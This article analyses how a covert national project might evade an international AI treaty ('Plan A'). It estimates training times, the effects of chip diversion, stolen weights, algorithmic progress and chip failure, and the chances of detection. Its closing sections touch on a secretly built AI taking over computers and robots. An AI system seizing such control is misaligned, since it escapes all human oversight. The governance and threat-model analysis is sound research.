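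The models will also be much larger by then. If training computation kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 operations in July 2025, the biggest runs at the start of 2029 would take about 1.4 × 10^29. At 40 percent utilisation, 500,000 chips could repeat Grok 4's run, the largest known today, in a month, but would need 22 years for the 2029 run. Growth may well slow before 2029, and a Chinese project could probably start from a Chinese company's weights instead of from nothing. Even so, a run that takes a leading company half a year in 2029 would be far beyond a cluster of this size.

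The ten years are also an estimate of how long the project would take to pull ahead of everyone else. Under Plan A, legal AI keeps improving until it reaches roughly the level of top human experts, and stays there from about 2035 to 2040. A covert model that reached that level in 2043 would give its owner little advantage. It could still be dangerous, and a cheater that only wanted help with biological weapons might get it much earlier. The ten-year estimate therefore can't be used as the warning time for a treaty like MIRI's, which tries to prevent any model beyond a certain size.

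### What would change the answer

The estimate assumes that progress comes mainly from computing power. A method that needed far less of it would let the covert project finish sooner, and several commenters think someone is likely to find one. One points out that, by a common estimate, a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, the same as a single H100. At that rate, 25 years of a person's life come to about 8 × 10^23 operations, which is below MIRI's limit for a training run and would take the reference cluster under six hours. Estimates of the brain's computation vary enormously, and nobody knows how to build a model that learns as efficiently, but the comparison is a reason to doubt that today's methods are close to the most efficient possible. If most new methods help only in very large runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for past ones, a small project would struggle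 even more than the scenario supposes.

Slow progress in permitted research matters almost as much, because under full publication nearly all of that progress would reach the covert project. If published methods became 3 times as efficient every year, the project could finish the run that would otherwise need 22 years on 500,000 chips in 3.8 years, by waiting almost three years and then training for 11 months. If regulators held the improvement to a factor of 1.5 a year, the quickest plan would take 7.9 years. Faster research would also help legal developers, so the project might reach a dangerous model sooner without getting closer to overtaking them.

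One commenter doubts that governments could slow research by more than half. The commenter imagines an Indian company publishing a paper about a training dataset that makes its AI more pleasant to use. Academics suspect that the dataset has also made the model more capable. The American regulator, which has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, opens talks with its Indian counterpart, but European and American companies copy the method before the talks make progress. Nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over it. The designers had hoped that compulsory publication would also weaken companies' motive to innovate, but according to another commenter, one of them has since accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

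The weights of legal models must also be kept from the project. If the project stole a model in 2035 that matched top human experts, it would have such a model about eight years earlier than if it had trained its own. It would still have few chips for running copies of the model or training a successor, so the theft would not necessarily put it in the lead. But it could spend the next five years trying to improve the model while legal developers held theirs at the same level.

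Finally, the decade applies only if the deal starts early enough. In the scenario, it begins about a year before AI can take over the programming work of AI research. One author thinks covert projects look manageable with that timing, and would be even less worrying with an earlier start but much more worrying if the deal came after AI could do that work. A project that began later would have capable AI researchers from its first day, so its small human staff would matter less. In a comment on the scenario's announcement, one of the authors gave a personal median forecast of 2028 or 2029 for advanced AI. If that is right, a deal in 2029 could easily be too late.

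Chip wear would hinder a covert project that lasted many years, but not a single training run of a few months. A commenter notes that most AI chips probably fail after about five years of use. Over 14 years, 500,000 chips in constant operation would provide 7 million chip-years, but a stock that lasted five years would provide only 2.5 million. The project would have to replace its entire stock nearly twice, and each purchase would give others another chance to detect it. It could run the chips more gently or buy spares in advance, though the spares would take up part of its hidden stock.

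### How much confidence the authors have

In *Plan A*, a post on further research written the day after the release, Larsen (2026) says that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. He thinks more work could improve the analysis considerably.

One of the designers estimates a risk of about 20 percent that, within the first ten years, a covert project would overtake the deal or come close enough to force the other side to abandon it. In the scenario, this takes more than a decade, but that is for a single project with 500,000 chips, while the 20 percent has to cover larger diversions, stolen weights and unexpected discoveries. The designer also thinks that neither side may attempt a significant covert project. If the chance of an attempt were 50 percent, an overall risk of 20 percent would mean that 40 percent of attempts succeeded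 or came close. A government should therefore not assume from the scenario that it would have ten years.

The authors also expect governments to find the project. In the scenario, both sides are very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, because they have reliable lie detectors and new ways to check what computers are doing without exposing private data. One author thinks such lie detectors are about two-thirds likely in a world like the scenario's, and adds that the case for Plan A doesn't particularly depend on them. Without them, both sides would have less reason to believe that no project had survived, although the authors still think others would very probably detect one of that size.

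Plan A would have developers avoid efficient but unsafe training methods, and a commenter asked what would stop a secret project from rediscovering them. Nothing in the plan would stop it directly, and the project might not need to rediscover much, since researchers would remember the methods they had been told to drop. If legal developers were using safer methods that took three times as much computation, the project's 0.25 percent of the world's chips could do as much training as 0.75 percent in legal use. That would hardly help the project overtake the rest of the world, but it would reach a dangerous model considerably sooner.

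Covert projects would matter more under a complete halt, because the legal frontier would stand still. One author imagines the year 2040, ten years after the world dismantled its chip industry. A hidden project with perhaps 100,000 chips has made its methods 10 to 100 times as efficient and is a few years from automating AI research, while governments are still negotiating over how to restart. The gain is only a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 a year, much slower than the field's past progress, yet it would cut the reference run to between 1.5 and 15 days. The author doesn't think the outcome is obvious.

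The commenter who had proposed dismantling the industry was less worried. The commenter thought that espionage would have a better than 70 percent chance of uncovering such a project, and that governments that had destroyed their own chip factories would then very likely bomb it. A secretly built AI would also have fewer computers and robots to take over than under Plan A. A ban on new chips would make replacements harder to get, so the project would be lucky to have most of its 100,000 chips still working in 2040.

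### What happens when the shortcuts combine

A violator that already knows its recipe is in a very different position from the scenario's project. It needs one run, and it can shorten that run in several ways at once:

| Violator's position | Training time |
|---|---|
| Reference run: 100,000 H100-equivalents, 5 × 10^26 operations | 146 days |
| Ten times the chips | 15 days |
| A third of the computation | 49 days |
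| A checkpoint with 10 percent of the work left | 15 days |
| All three together | 12 hours |

The three savings multiply, so together they shorten the run by a factor of 300. The last row is unrealistic today, because a million chips would be 5 percent of the world stock, well outside the supplement's range. With 100,000 chips and the other two advantages, the run would take five days. But by early 2029, a million chips might be only 0.5 percent of the stock, which is the designer's median for a Chinese project. The advantages also tend to occur together, because a state with a nearly finished frontier model probably also has the people and methods that produced it.

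A real project would take longer than 12 hours to go from checkpoint to dangerous model. If the remaining work were reinforcement learning at 10 percent utilisation, it would take about two days. If it included 100 sequential rounds of attempts at an hour each, it would take more than four days, however large the cluster.

Breakdowns would be a bigger problem than in a long run. At the rate per chip that Meta experienced while training Llama 3, a cluster of a million chips would be interrupted unexpectedly every three minutes. Companies that train on clusters of this size must have ways to keep going when parts fail, and a covert team would need to master them before it started. It would have little chance to practise without running the cluster, which would draw about 1,000 megawatts and might attract attention.

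The team would then have to test whether the model could do what they wanted. Some tests take minutes, but a model meant to do research projects lasting several days needs tests that last about as long. If it failed, the engineers would have to work out why and train it again. Because the computing time is so short, people's decisions and the tests would take up most of the schedule, and the whole job might take a few weeks.

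Other governments could count on almost none of that time. They would have to detect the violator while it was gathering chips and building the site, or notice signs that it had obtained the checkpoint. If the violator had developed the model legally, there would be no theft to notice. The United States and China are the countries most likely to be in that position, and Plan A depends on both of them keeping the deal.
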